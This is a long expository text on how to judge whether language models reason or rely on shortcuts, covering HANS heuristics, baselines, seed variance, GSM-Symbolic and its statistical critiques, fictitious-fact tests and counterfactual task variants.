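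### What R leaves open

There is little reason to trust that second assumption on HANS, because its entailed and conflict items come from different templates. If *h* is lower on conflict items than on entailed items, the formula overstates *R* by the difference between the two values of *h*, multiplied by 1 − *R*. A model that makes no inferences and defaults to "entailment" on 95% of entailed items and 60% of conflict items gets the same scores as the worked example, so the formula estimates its *R* as 0.35 when the true value is zero.

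If a model has learned a second cue, such as that "if" often goes with "neutral", it will answer "entailment" less often on conflict items that contain "if". The formula will count this as inference, because *R* measures how far the answers vary with the right label, whatever the cause.

When *h* is close to 1, the estimate also barely reflects inference on the entailed items, because the default alone gets nearly all of them right. *R* is then roughly the accuracy on conflict items. If a model were much better at confirming valid inferences than at rejecting invalid ones, *R* would not show the difference.

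The model may not have a separate inference and default. It may instead give each item a single score for how likely entailment is, and answer "entailment" whenever the score passes a threshold. Psychologists call this signal detection theory. If the scores for entailed and conflict items follow normal distributions with the same spread, accuracies of 95% and 40% mean that the two averages are 1.39 standard deviations apart. With the threshold halfway between them, the same model would score about 76% on each half. Its *R* would be 0.51 instead of 0.35, although it would be using the same information.

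So *R* is a better summary than conflict accuracy, because it removes the effect of a constant preference for one label. But it isn't a count of the items a model has reasoned about.

### What larger language models score on HANS

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, prompted eight models with HANS items without first training them on MNLI. In some conditions, the prompt also included three solved MNLI examples. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on a small part of MNLI.

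The first four rows of the table cover all three heuristics, and the remaining rows cover only the lexical overlap items from Yuan and colleagues. Accuracies are percentages.

| Who answered | Entailed | Conflict | *R* | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 75 | 77 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| BERT, trained on MNLI | 97 | 12 | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on MNLI | 99.9 | 39.2 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
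| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on MNLI | 99.2 | 45.1 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 96.7 | 100.0 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B, no examples | 53.9 | 96.2 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B, no examples | 66.9 | 40.7 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B, three examples | 100.0 | 3.6 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B both scored over 90% on MNLI but below 50% on the conflict items. They share BERT's strong default, but their answers depend much more on the right label than BERT's did. Not all language models score this low. In 2024, GPT-4 got every conflict item right for lexical overlap, and 73.5% and 80.0% right for the other two heuristics, where its *R* was 0.69 and 0.77.

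The two rows for LLaMA2-Chat-70B show that conflict accuracy can be misleading by itself. Adding three examples to the prompt lowered it from 40.7% to 3.6%, mostly because the model went from answering "entailment" on about six items in ten to answering it nearly always. The model had hardly distinguished the two kinds of item without the examples, so the drop reflects little loss of ability.

Mistral-7B has the opposite default. It rejected almost half of the valid inferences, so its 96.2% on the conflict items doesn't show near-perfect understanding.

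A model can produce the score pattern that a heuristic predicts without using the heuristic. With three examples in the prompt, ChatGLM3-6B scored 100% on the entailed items and 0% on the conflict items for all three heuristics. It also scored only 35.6% on a balanced selection of ordinary MNLI items, where always answering "entailment" would give 33.3%. The most likely explanation is that it gave the same answer to nearly every item, whether or not any words overlapped. BERT scored 84% on MNLI, which rules out this explanation for its results.

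The two-process model can't describe some results. LLaMA2-Chat-13B scored 95.9% on the constituent items where "entailment" was correct and 0.8% on those where it wasn't, so *R* comes out at −0.03, and a share can't be negative. LLaMA2 output "entailment" slightly more often on the second kind of item, so *R* and *h* can't both have been the same for the two kinds.

An experiment by Gao and colleagues resembles Jacoby's test of changing one estimate and not the other. They wrote sound advice and misleading advice for judging the items. Then they trained Llama 3.1 8B towards the right answers when the text included the sound advice, and away from them when it included the misleading advice. Conflict accuracy rose from 39.2% to 47.5%, and entailed accuracy fell from 99.9% to 98.7%. Becoming less likely to answer "entailment" in general could account for only about one point of the eight-point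 gain, so almost all of the gain is in *R*. The result doesn't show whether the model learned to infer or learned a better cue.

Papers don't always report accuracy on each half separately. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, scores 52.3% overall. On a balanced test that implies an *R* of about 0.05, but the model could have scored 100% on one half and 4.6% on the other, or 52.3% on both. How often a model answers "entailment" also limits its possible accuracy on the conflict items. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that its baseline models answer "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS items. Since half of the items are entailed, such a model can get at most 10.6% of the conflict items right.

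### How large a test has to be

The same percentage is stronger evidence against luck when there are more items. A guesser gets at least 56 of 100 two-choice items right about 14% of the time, but gets at least 560 of 1,000 right less than once in 10,000 attempts. In both cases, a model that scores 56% is only six percentage points above the guesser's average of 50%.

Statistical significance is even less informative when the baseline is a score of zero predicted by a shortcut. A model that always follows the overlap heuristic gets no conflict items right, so a single right answer refutes the prediction, however many items there are. Nobody thinks a trained network follows a heuristic that strictly, so a more reasonable prediction allows for some random departures, with their rate estimated from accuracy on entailed items, as it was for the conjunctions.

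These calculations treat every item as independent evidence. The 1,000 items from one HANS template have the same grammar and differ mainly in who does what to whom, so a model that gets one of them right will often get most of them right. BERT averaged 12% over the 15 kinds of conflict item. The standard error of that average is about 0.3 points if we count 15,000 independent items, but about 4 points if we treat the 15 constructions as the sample. The larger figure applies when predicting how BERT would do on constructions that aren't in HANS.

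### What happens when researchers pick the best run

A test large enough to measure one trained model very precisely can still be a poor guide to how the next one will perform. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained network. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

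On MNLI, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Their accuracy on the lexical overlap conflict items ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. On the sentences with subject and object swapped, where the original BERT had scored 0%, the runs scored between 0% and 66%, with a mean of 19%. On the conjunctions, they scored between 12% and 72%.

There were 5,000 lexical overlap conflict items, so the sampling error for any one run is under a percentage point. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the runs that did relatively well on lexical overlap used syntactic features, while the others came close to ignoring word order. One run's score, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence about what BERT learns from MNLI.

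Choosing the best run inflates the score. If scores follow a normal distribution with the mean and spread that McCoy, Min and Linzen found, the best of five runs will average about 42% and the best of 20 about 50%. A researcher who reported only the best of 20 would conclude that the model performs at chance on these items, although the typical run scores 22 points below chance.

On a small test, luck can also raise the best score above chance. If 20 pure guessers each answer 100 two-choice items, the best of them will average about 59 right answers, so 56 would be unimpressive for the best of 20 runs.

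If the best run reliably rejects swapped sentences, that is enough to show that a model trained this way can do so. A researcher can test that run again on new items to check that it wasn't just lucky. But the best run doesn't show that BERT trained on MNLI generally rejects swapped sentences, and the 100 runs show that it generally doesn't.

In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, Chien and Kalita (2019) trained a BERT of the same size on MNLI. It scored 72.9% on the swapped sentences, more than any of the 100 runs, and a larger BERT scored 99.4%. But both sizes scored 0% on main clauses that follow an "if" clause, where the best of the 100 runs had reached only 3%. Some of BERT's failures on HANS therefore vary widely between training runs, while others hardly vary.

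### Why chance is a weak baseline for free-form answers

HANS has two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50%. When the model has to write out a number instead, chance is close to zero. A uniform guess among the whole numbers from 0 to 99 is right 1% of the time, and most arithmetic questions don't state a range. Almost any score on such questions is therefore significantly above chance, even one from a very crude method.

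Suppose someone in a word problem has 12 apples and gives away 4. A program that ignores the words can add, subtract, multiply or divide the two numbers, which gives 16, 8, 48 or 3. If it picks one of these at random, it will score 25% on problems of this kind. That is far above chance, even though the program can't distinguish giving apples away from buying more, so 25% is a better baseline than zero for such problems.

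An experiment by Gao and colleagues shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 200 examples of a function that returns the number halfway between its two inputs, such as 10 for 8 and 12. In training, the inputs always differ by 4, so "add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second" both fit every example. On the test items the two rules give different answers, such as 19 and 3 for the inputs 17 and 5.

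With ordinary training, the model scored 65.3% if the first rule counts as right and 34.7% if the second does. Both scores are far above chance. They add up to 100%, which suggests that the model followed one of the two rules on every item. This is strong evidence that it had learned to add or subtract 2, but no evidence that it had learned which rule the researchers intended, because nothing in the examples favoured either. The baseline for choosing between the two rules is 50%, and whether the model beats it depends only on which rule we count as right.

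An advantage of free-form answers is that the wrong ones are more informative. On HANS, every error on a conflict item is the same answer, "entailment", whether it came from the heuristic or from a failed attempt at inference. When a model adds 7 and 5 in base nine, an answer of 12 points to a remembered base-ten sum, while 14 is probably a slip. A model that has memorised a school mathematics problem will give one particular wrong number when GSM-Symbolic changes the figures. By counting how often that number appears, a researcher can estimate how often the model used the shortcut without assuming that every other answer was a guess.

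## Measuring what survives changed numbers and irrelevant details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 models on problems from GSM8K with the numbers changed. GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Scores mostly fell, and the researchers suggested that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning. Critics disputed the statistics, and the paper's 2025 revision includes a reply.

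### How one problem becomes fifty

In one GSM8K problem, a woman has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. The question is how many balls were in the tube, and the answer is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14.

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned this problem into a template by replacing the names and numbers with variables. They gave each variable a range and required the four kinds of toy to add up to the total. A program can then draw new values and compute the new answer. They wrote templates for 100 problems and generated 50 versions of each, making 50 tests with one version of every problem. Each model therefore has one score on the originals and 50 on the variants. The prompts included eight solved examples with the steps written out.

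In the toy template, the tube holds between 85 and 200 balls, so a memorized answer of 14 is always wrong. But a model that memorized the steps would still do well, because subtracting the three smaller numbers from the total works in all 50 versions.

Other variants also change the steps. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. One added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after the first 25 minutes, which makes the answer $24. A second added clause takes 25% off bills above $10, which makes the answer $18.

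The last set, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that should not change the answer. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. A model that turns every number into an operation will get this wrong, so the problem is a conflict item for that shortcut.

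### What the models scored in 2024

The table gives accuracy in per cent for seven of the 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
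| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues report that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the originals than on a typical variant test, usually by more than one standard deviation of the 50 scores. The size of the drop varied a lot, with Phi-2 losing 11.6 points and GPT-4o losing 0.1.

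Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy far more than changing the numbers did. Mirzadeh and colleagues report a drop of over 65% for Phi-3-mini, measured from its accuracy on the original GSM8K problems. They added the clauses to problems whose numbers they had already changed, so the clause alone lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 18.0%, or 62.7 points. By the same measure, GPT-4o lost 31.8 points and o1-preview lost 15.3.

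The accuracy that remains on the problems with new numbers is also large. Guessing a number or recalling the original answers would score close to zero, so almost all of Phi-3-mini's 80.7% is residual accuracy.

### Could the drop be luck?

A model's score will vary between sets of 100 problems even if its ability doesn't, as Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) point out in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a reply on the ICLR Blogposts site. If a model gets each problem right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its score has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100). For Phi-3-mini, with *p* = 0.807, this is 3.9 points. Its 50 scores on the variants had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so the variation that Mirzadeh and colleagues found noteworthy is smaller than this formula predicts.

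Ivanova and colleagues then used Fisher's exact test to compare each model's score on the originals with its score on the variants. At the 5% level, three models did worse on the variants (Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and Phi-2) and one did better (Llama 3 8B). They found no significant difference for the other 21.

Two of those four results may come from misprints. The *GSM-Symbolic* appendix table gives Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version the same average on the variants, 25.6%, and the same standard deviation, 3.25, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama 3 8B also share an average and a standard deviation, although they scored 61% and 74% on the originals. Different models are very unlikely to match so exactly. If the shared figures belong to the instruction-tuned versions, we don't know whether Gemma 7B lost 24 points or Llama 3 8B gained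 14.

A non-significant result is also weak evidence that there was no drop. A score of 85% on 100 problems has a standard error of 3.6 points, so this test will usually miss a drop of four or five points. Ivanova and colleagues therefore also looked for a trend across models. They picked one model from each of seven families and compared each model's two scores with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the direction and relative size of the differences. The result was *p* = 0.047 with the largest model from each family and *p* = 0.078 with the smallest, which is weak evidence of a general decline. For the irrelevant clauses, *p* was 0.016 both times, the lowest value the Wilcoxon test can give with seven models, and all 25 models did significantly worse.

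In the revised paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues defend the smaller drops with a one-sample t-test. By this test, nearly all the models they show, except Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, score significantly differently on the originals and the variants. The two sides disagree because they treat the original score differently. The t-test treats Phi-3-mini's original score of 85% as exact. The average of its 50 variant scores has a standard error of 2.9/√50 = 0.4 points, so a gap of 4.3 points is about ten standard errors. If the 85% is a sample with a standard error of 3.6 points, the same gap is about 1.2 standard errors.

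Neither test fits the design very well. If the originals are no easier than the variants, the original test is one more version of each template, and its score should look like one of the other 50. Phi-3-mini's original score is 1.5 standard deviations above the average of the 50, and about 7% of tests would score that high by chance. Gemma 2 9B Instruct's is 2.6 standard deviations above and Phi-2's is 3.3, which would rarely happen by chance. So the originals probably were easier for some of the models.

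Mirzadeh and colleagues also reject the assumption that a reasoner gets each problem right with some probability. They think someone who really understands a problem should still solve it when only the names change, and someone who doesn't should still fail. Gemma 2 9B didn't behave this way. They admit that people aren't perfectly consistent either, but they expect very few slips on problems this easy. They also accept that the drops aren't significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions. Their standard is a useful measure of consistency, but a model can fall short of it by a little or a lot, and it's hard to see why a few slips would show that a model doesn't reason at all.

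### Bigger numbers make harder sums

The original problems could be easier for a model even if it hasn't memorised them. Ivanova and colleagues point out that the toy template draws totals between 100 and 500, so it can't generate the original problem, in which the total is 62. They measured how often two models correctly add numbers of different lengths, and used the results to estimate how often each would get all three sums in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original values. That 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9 points that the model lost across all 100 templates. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the estimated gap was only 0.8 points.

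This is one of 100 templates, and the others may differ. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked arithmetic more directly by extracting the equations from Gemma 2 9B's written solutions. The model got 98.9% of these equations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a problem takes three calculations, the chance of getting them all right falls from 96.7% to 95.0%. Arithmetic errors would then explain less than two of the 7.9 points the model lost.

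Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. Their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty, so it accounts for the link between an original and its 50 versions. Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants, before any correction for running 20 tests. The eight included Llama 3 8B but not Gemma 7B, so neither of the suspicious results from 2024 reappeared.

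Długosz and colleagues also confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. When they controlled for the size of the numbers, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. They then tried four new prompts. Two reworded the solved examples, one of them with headings that listed the known quantities first. The other two asked for a short Python program, which a computer then ran. For five of the eight models, the drop wasn't significant with any of the four prompts.

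The other three models each showed a different pattern. Phi-2 still did worse on the variants with either set of reworded examples, but not when it wrote programs, which suggests that arithmetic caused the drop. Gemma 2B's drop remained with the simply reworded examples but not with those that listed the quantities first, so it may have matched numbers to the wrong things. Phi-3.5-mini showed a barely significant drop with one of the program prompts.

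Długosz and colleagues conclude that only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, seem to rely purely on learned patterns. But they reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations of the drop, and that doesn't justify the word "purely". Gemma 2 9B still solved 79.1% of the variants in the 2024 results, and whatever explains its eight-point drop may not explain those correct answers. Długosz and colleagues also say they can't rule out extreme sensitivity to prompt format.

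### Do the models copy steps from their training data?

Changing the numbers tests for only one of two kinds of copying: a model that recalls answers will fail on the variants. Phi-3-mini scored 85.0% on the originals and 80.7% on the variants, so recalled answers probably account for no more than about four of its 85 right answers per 100 questions, and for fewer if larger numbers or luck contributed to the drop.

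The same steps solve a problem when its numbers change, so a model that copied those steps perfectly and could do arithmetic would lose no accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues' hypothesis that models copy steps therefore doesn't by itself predict a drop on the variants. High accuracy doesn't refute the hypothesis either, because Mirzadeh and colleagues define reasoning as taking logical steps towards a *novel* goal, and solving a familiar problem with new numbers is hardly a novel goal.

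The versions with added clauses are a better test because the model has to take steps the original didn't need. With two added clauses, o1-preview scored 94.0% and GPT-4o scored 88.0%, so these models can do more than repeat the solutions to the 100 originals. They could still have learned from other problems with price cuts and discounts.

Phi-3-mini did much worse. It scored 85.9% with one clause removed, 80.7% with the usual number, 63.4% with one added and 37.5% with two added. Mirzadeh and colleagues think such accelerating declines support their hypothesis. Ivanova and colleagues reply that extra clauses add arithmetic, and each added step lowers the chance of getting the whole problem right. But if each clause added the same number of equally hard steps, accuracy would fall by the same proportion each time. Phi-3-mini kept 94% of its accuracy at the first increase, 79% at the second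 and 59% at the third. So either the later clauses are harder or the model makes more errors per step on longer problems. A student near the limit of their ability could show the same pattern.

The problems with irrelevant clauses test most directly whether models copy steps. Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the eight solved examples in the prompt with eight solved versions of the same problem that left out the irrelevant clause. For the kiwi problem, every example would add Friday's kiwis, Saturday's kiwis and twice Friday's. A model that copied these steps would get the right answer, yet several models did no better than before. Ivanova and colleagues observe that this might mean the models are bad at matching patterns in the prompt. Some models that were weaker on the ordinary problems improved a lot, and those may well have been copying the steps.

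The mistakes on problems with irrelevant clauses fit better with a habit of using every number in the problem, which usually works in school mathematics. They don't fit a simple account in which models repeat the nearest solution they have seen. Mirzadeh and colleagues give examples of the habit but don't report how many of the wrong answers it would explain.

### Were the irrelevant clauses irrelevant?

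Some of the mistakes are clear. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the question is how much he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291. Other cases are less clear. One strange problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyers intend to give away three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $60. Both o1 models also read the question strangely, leaving out the donated items and answering $39.

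*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to separate the two kinds of case. Mirzadeh and colleagues never released GSM-NoOp, so Claude Opus 4.6 was prompted to add an irrelevant clause to 1,000 of the problems with new numbers, and 945 of the results were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant. It accepted only 117, such as a discount for buying at least 50 anchors in a problem where the customer buys fewer. It rejected a clause stating that a review had changed three of a player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, which could change the player's points.

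On the unfiltered problems, accuracy fell by almost as much as in 2024. On the filtered ones, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost zero to two points, with no statistically significant drops. The GPT-4o version was from August 2024, so progress in the models can't explain why its drop nearly disappeared.

This is good evidence that ambiguous clauses caused most of the drop on the new problems. It is weaker evidence about the original problems, which may have been less ambiguous. The filter could also have removed problems that were clear but difficult. Both judges were language models, and they might label a clause ambiguous because language models tend to use it. GPT-5.5 accepted 12% of the clauses and Claude Opus, the second judge, accepted 36%. The two agreed poorly (κ = 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The drop was close to zero with either judge's selection,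 which is reassuring, but 117 problems are too few to rule out a drop of a few points.

Ambiguity does not excuse every mistake, either. A small kiwi still counts as a kiwi, even if it is natural to wonder why the problem mentions its size. People may also be misled by such details. A fair test would use clauses that human readers had checked and count how many wrong answers come from using the extra number.

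### Three ways to summarise one result

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) applies the template method to longer texts. It takes the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, with 12 questions about each, and makes ten fictitious versions of every article by replacing the people, places, companies, dates and quantities. Rules keep each version coherent, so events stay in order and parts still add up to their totals. One question is how many years passed between the liberation of an invented country in 1938 and the founding of its government in 1949. The text contains everything needed for the answer, but knowledge of the real country no longer helps.

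Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.67% of the questions correctly for the real articles and 92.30% for the fictitious ones. There are at least three ways to summarise the change:

drop = original − variant = 95.67 − 92.30 = 3.37 points

share retained = (variant − chance)/(original − chance)

error ratio = (100 − variant)/(100 − original) = 7.70/4.33 = 1.78

The share retained depends on the chance level. Four of the 12 questions about each article can't be answered from the text, and the correct response to those is "Cannot be determined", the exact wording specified in the prompt. A program that always gave this response would score 33.3%. After that baseline is subtracted from both scores, Claude retained 58.97/62.34, or 94.6%. Treating the chance level as zero, because the model writes its own short answers, would give 92.30/95.67, or 96.5%.

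The next table applies the three measures to several results. Chance, accuracy and share retained are in per cent, and the drop is in percentage points. For tests that add an irrelevant clause, "original" means the same kind of problem without the clause.

| Model and change | Chance | Original | Variant | Drop | Retained | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, fictitious facts | 33.3 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 3.4 | 94.6 | 1.8 |
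| OLMo 3 7B Think, fictitious facts | 33.3 | 80.9 | 75.6 | 5.3 | 88.8 | 1.3 |
| Phi-3-mini, new numbers | 0 | 85.0 | 80.7 | 4.3 | 94.9 | 1.3 |
| Phi-3-mini, irrelevant clause | 0 | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 | 22.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, irrelevant clause | 0 | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 | 66.5 | 7.2 |

The measures can rank models in opposite orders. The irrelevant clause lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy by nearly twice as many points as GPT-4o's, and Phi-3-mini retained a much smaller share of its accuracy. Yet GPT-4o has the higher error ratio, because it made so few errors to begin with. The order of Claude and OLMo on the fictitious articles also depends on the measure.

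Two models can lose the same amount of accuracy while their error rates rise by different proportions. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) compares accuracy on mathematics problems before and after changes to their wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 94.62% to 91.16% and a Claude Opus model from 75.38% to 72.11%, so both lost a little over three percentage points. But Gemini's error rate rose by 64% and the Claude model's by 13%.

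Someone who wants to use a model on unfamiliar material may care most about the error ratio, since an increase from 4.3 to 7.7 errors per 100 answers means nearly twice as many to correct. The share retained is more relevant to whether the original score reflected an ability, because it estimates how much of the above-chance accuracy survives without whatever the variant removed. The error ratio is a poor guide to that, since a model that fell from 99% to 97% would make three times as many errors but keep almost all of its accuracy.

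All three can mislead if the variant affects only some of the questions. In *MemoReason*, the right answer changes with the facts in only four of the 12 questions about each article. In another four it stays the same, and in the last four it is always "Cannot be determined". Three of the four questions with changing answers require some reasoning, and the fourth only requires finding a fact in the text. On the three reasoning questions, Claude's accuracy fell by 7.8 points, more than twice the overall drop.

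Tighidet and colleagues report that Claude got 325 of the 3,000 fictitious versions of these questions wrong, an accuracy of 89.2%, so its accuracy on the real versions must have been about 97.0%, or nine errors in 300 questions. With a chance level near zero, the share retained is 92%, and the error ratio is 3.6. The ratio is imprecise because it depends on those nine errors. With 13 errors, it would have been 2.5.

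A drop in accuracy is also a net change. Over the whole test, of the questions Claude answered correctly about the real article, it got 5.5% wrong in the fictitious version. Of its correct answers on fictitious versions, 2.1% were to questions it had got wrong about the real article. Per 100 fictitious questions, it therefore lost about 5.3 correct answers and gained 1.9, a net drop of 3.4. By Mirzadeh and colleagues' strict standard, a true reasoner would have no losses or gains.

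If Claude was recalling real facts, it should have answered questions about the fictitious article with the real article's answers. Tighidet and colleagues counted such errors and report a rate of 2.0% for Claude on the reasoning questions, and between 1.0% and 3.2% for the nine models they tested. These rates look lower than they should, because the method described in an appendix averages over questions and counts any question without errors as zero. The published figures for Claude fit this method. A rate of 2.0% over 300 questions with ten versions each could then mean up to 60 recalled answers, which is still less than a fifth of the 325 errors.

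Familiarity must therefore help in some other way. Real names and dates might make a text easier to follow, or Claude might use what it knows to check an answer it has worked out. When Tighidet and colleagues changed only the numbers and dates, Qwen3.5-35B still lost 4.5 points on questions whose answers stayed the same, so the effect doesn't come only from odd invented names. Claude's other 2,675 answers to the reasoning questions were right even though the articles' facts were invented, so it can't simply have remembered them. It could still have relied on having seen many questions of the same kind.

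## What success under changed rules shows

A model that has learned a method from thousands of similar questions can still use it when the numbers or facts change. Wu and colleagues instead changed a rule that the usual answers depend on. They tested GPT-4 and three other models from 2023 on 11 tasks, each with a default version under the usual conditions and at least one counterfactual version.

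In the counterfactual versions, the models had to add in bases other than ten, run and write programs in an invented form of Python that counts positions from 1 instead of 0, and find the subject and verb of sentences with an unusual word order. They judged what follows from false premises, located objects in a room where the compass directions had been changed, and drew things upside down or on their side. They also gave fingerings for chords on a retuned guitar or ukulele, named notes of famous tunes in other keys, judged whether chess openings were legal with the knights and bishops swapped, and played the card game SET with one rule inverted.

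### One sum in two bases

In base ten, 48 + 36 is 84. The ones column adds up to fourteen, so we write 4 and carry 1, and the left column adds up to 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. In base nine, we carry when a column reaches nine. Fourteen is one nine with five left over, so we write 5 and carry 1. The left column again adds up to 8, so the answer is 85.

Wu and colleagues treat a task as a function *f*(*w*, *x*), where *x* is the input and *w* is the set of conditions that apply, such as the number base. A model with a general method uses both, but a model whose method only works in base ten will compute *f*(base ten, *x*) whatever base the prompt specifies. Wu and colleagues kept only the base-nine sums whose answers differ from the base-ten ones. This makes every sum a conflict item, as half the items in HANS are, so the base-ten model would score zero.

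A model could also fail because it didn't understand the new rule. Wu and colleagues tested for this with what they call a counterfactual comprehension check, a much simpler question that depends on the same rule. For base nine, they asked which number comes after a given one. Half of the 200 given numbers end in 8, so adding one requires a carry, and the other half end in 0, so it doesn't. GPT-4 got 90% of them right, while a model that always carried, or never did, would get at most half.

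### GPT-4's scores and the chance level

The table gives GPT-4's percentage accuracy when prompted to think step by step. The last column is its score on the comprehension check for the changed rule.

| Task | Changed rule | Default | Changed | Chance | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base nine | 98.2 | 38.6 | near 0 | 90.0 |
| Running a program | Positions count from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | near 0 | 90.9 |
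| Locating three objects | North and south swapped | 98.0 | 71.0 | 16.7 | 100 |
| Locating three objects | Directions rotated (mean of three rotations) | 98.0 | 15.3 | 16.7 | 100 |
| Legal chess openings | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 50 | 100 |
| Completing a SET | Number rule inverted | 100 | 61.0 | 10 | 96.0 |

The 10% for SET is the score of a guesser who picks one of the ten other cards on the board.

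The models scored above random on most of the changed tasks, and Wu and colleagues infer from this that the models have "some degree" of each ability. The models also scored lower than they did under the usual conditions, which Wu and colleagues take to show that the models rely in part on procedures that only work under those conditions.

In two rows of the table, accuracy is not reliably above chance. GPT-4's 53.6% on chess is about 1.4 standard errors above 50% with 400 openings, which could easily be luck. But a model that applied the usual rules as accurately as GPT-4 did by default would score only about 12%, because every opening in the test is legal with one arrangement of the pieces and illegal with the other. Information about the swap seems to have stopped GPT-4 from answering by the usual rules without helping it answer correctly.

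GPT-4's base-nine score is well above chance, but it's weaker evidence than it looks, because a program can score that high without handling carrying properly. If we read the base-nine answer as an ordinary number, it equals the base-ten answer plus 1 if the ones column carries and plus 10 if the tens column carries. A program that adds in base ten and then always adds 10 will therefore be right whenever only the tens column carries. This happens in about 41% of random two-digit sums whose answers differ between the bases, slightly more than GPT-4's score of 38.6%. GPT-4 probably didn't use this method.

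SET has a similar weakness. A valid set of three cards has to satisfy separate rules for colour, shape, shading and number, and only the number rule changed. Once two cards are given, the other three rules determine the colour, shape and shading of the third. If the rest of the board is random, about nine boards in ten will have only one card that fits, so a player could ignore the changed rule and still score about 90%. GPT-4's 61% therefore shows that it could often apply the three unchanged rules, but is little evidence of whether it could use the new one.

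Wu and colleagues got a stronger result for base nine in a follow-up experiment, where they put solved sums in the prompt with the carrying spelled out. One solved sum raised GPT-4's accuracy from 38.6% to 48.1%, and 16 raised it to 88.4%. There are 72 × 72 = 5,184 ways to add two two-digit numbers in base nine, so 16 examples can't have supplied many of the answers. They could supply a method, which GPT-4 must then have applied to new sums. Wu and colleagues stress that accuracy was still 11.5 points lower than in base ten, but the 88.4% matters more for judging whether GPT-4 had any general ability to add.

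### Scores that rise and fall together

Wu and colleagues also argue from correlations. Where GPT-4 did worse on a default task, it tended to do worse on the changed one too. They found this when they made sums longer, asked for later notes in a tune, hid more of the cards in a SET, or compared types of chord. They think this points to some reasoning that transfers between the usual conditions and the changed ones. The results for addition, again in per cent, were:

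| Digits in each number | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 3 | 56.8 | 32.2 | 87.1 | 24.2 | 33.2 |
| 4 | 24.0 | 14.6 | 83.4 | 8.9 | 9.1 |

Accuracy falls in every column of the table as the numbers get longer. Longer sums are harder by almost any method, so two unrelated methods would produce the same pattern. Wu and colleagues note that the correlations aren't necessarily causal, and they interpret the same table as evidence of memorisation, because accuracy fell much more slowly in base ten than in the other bases.

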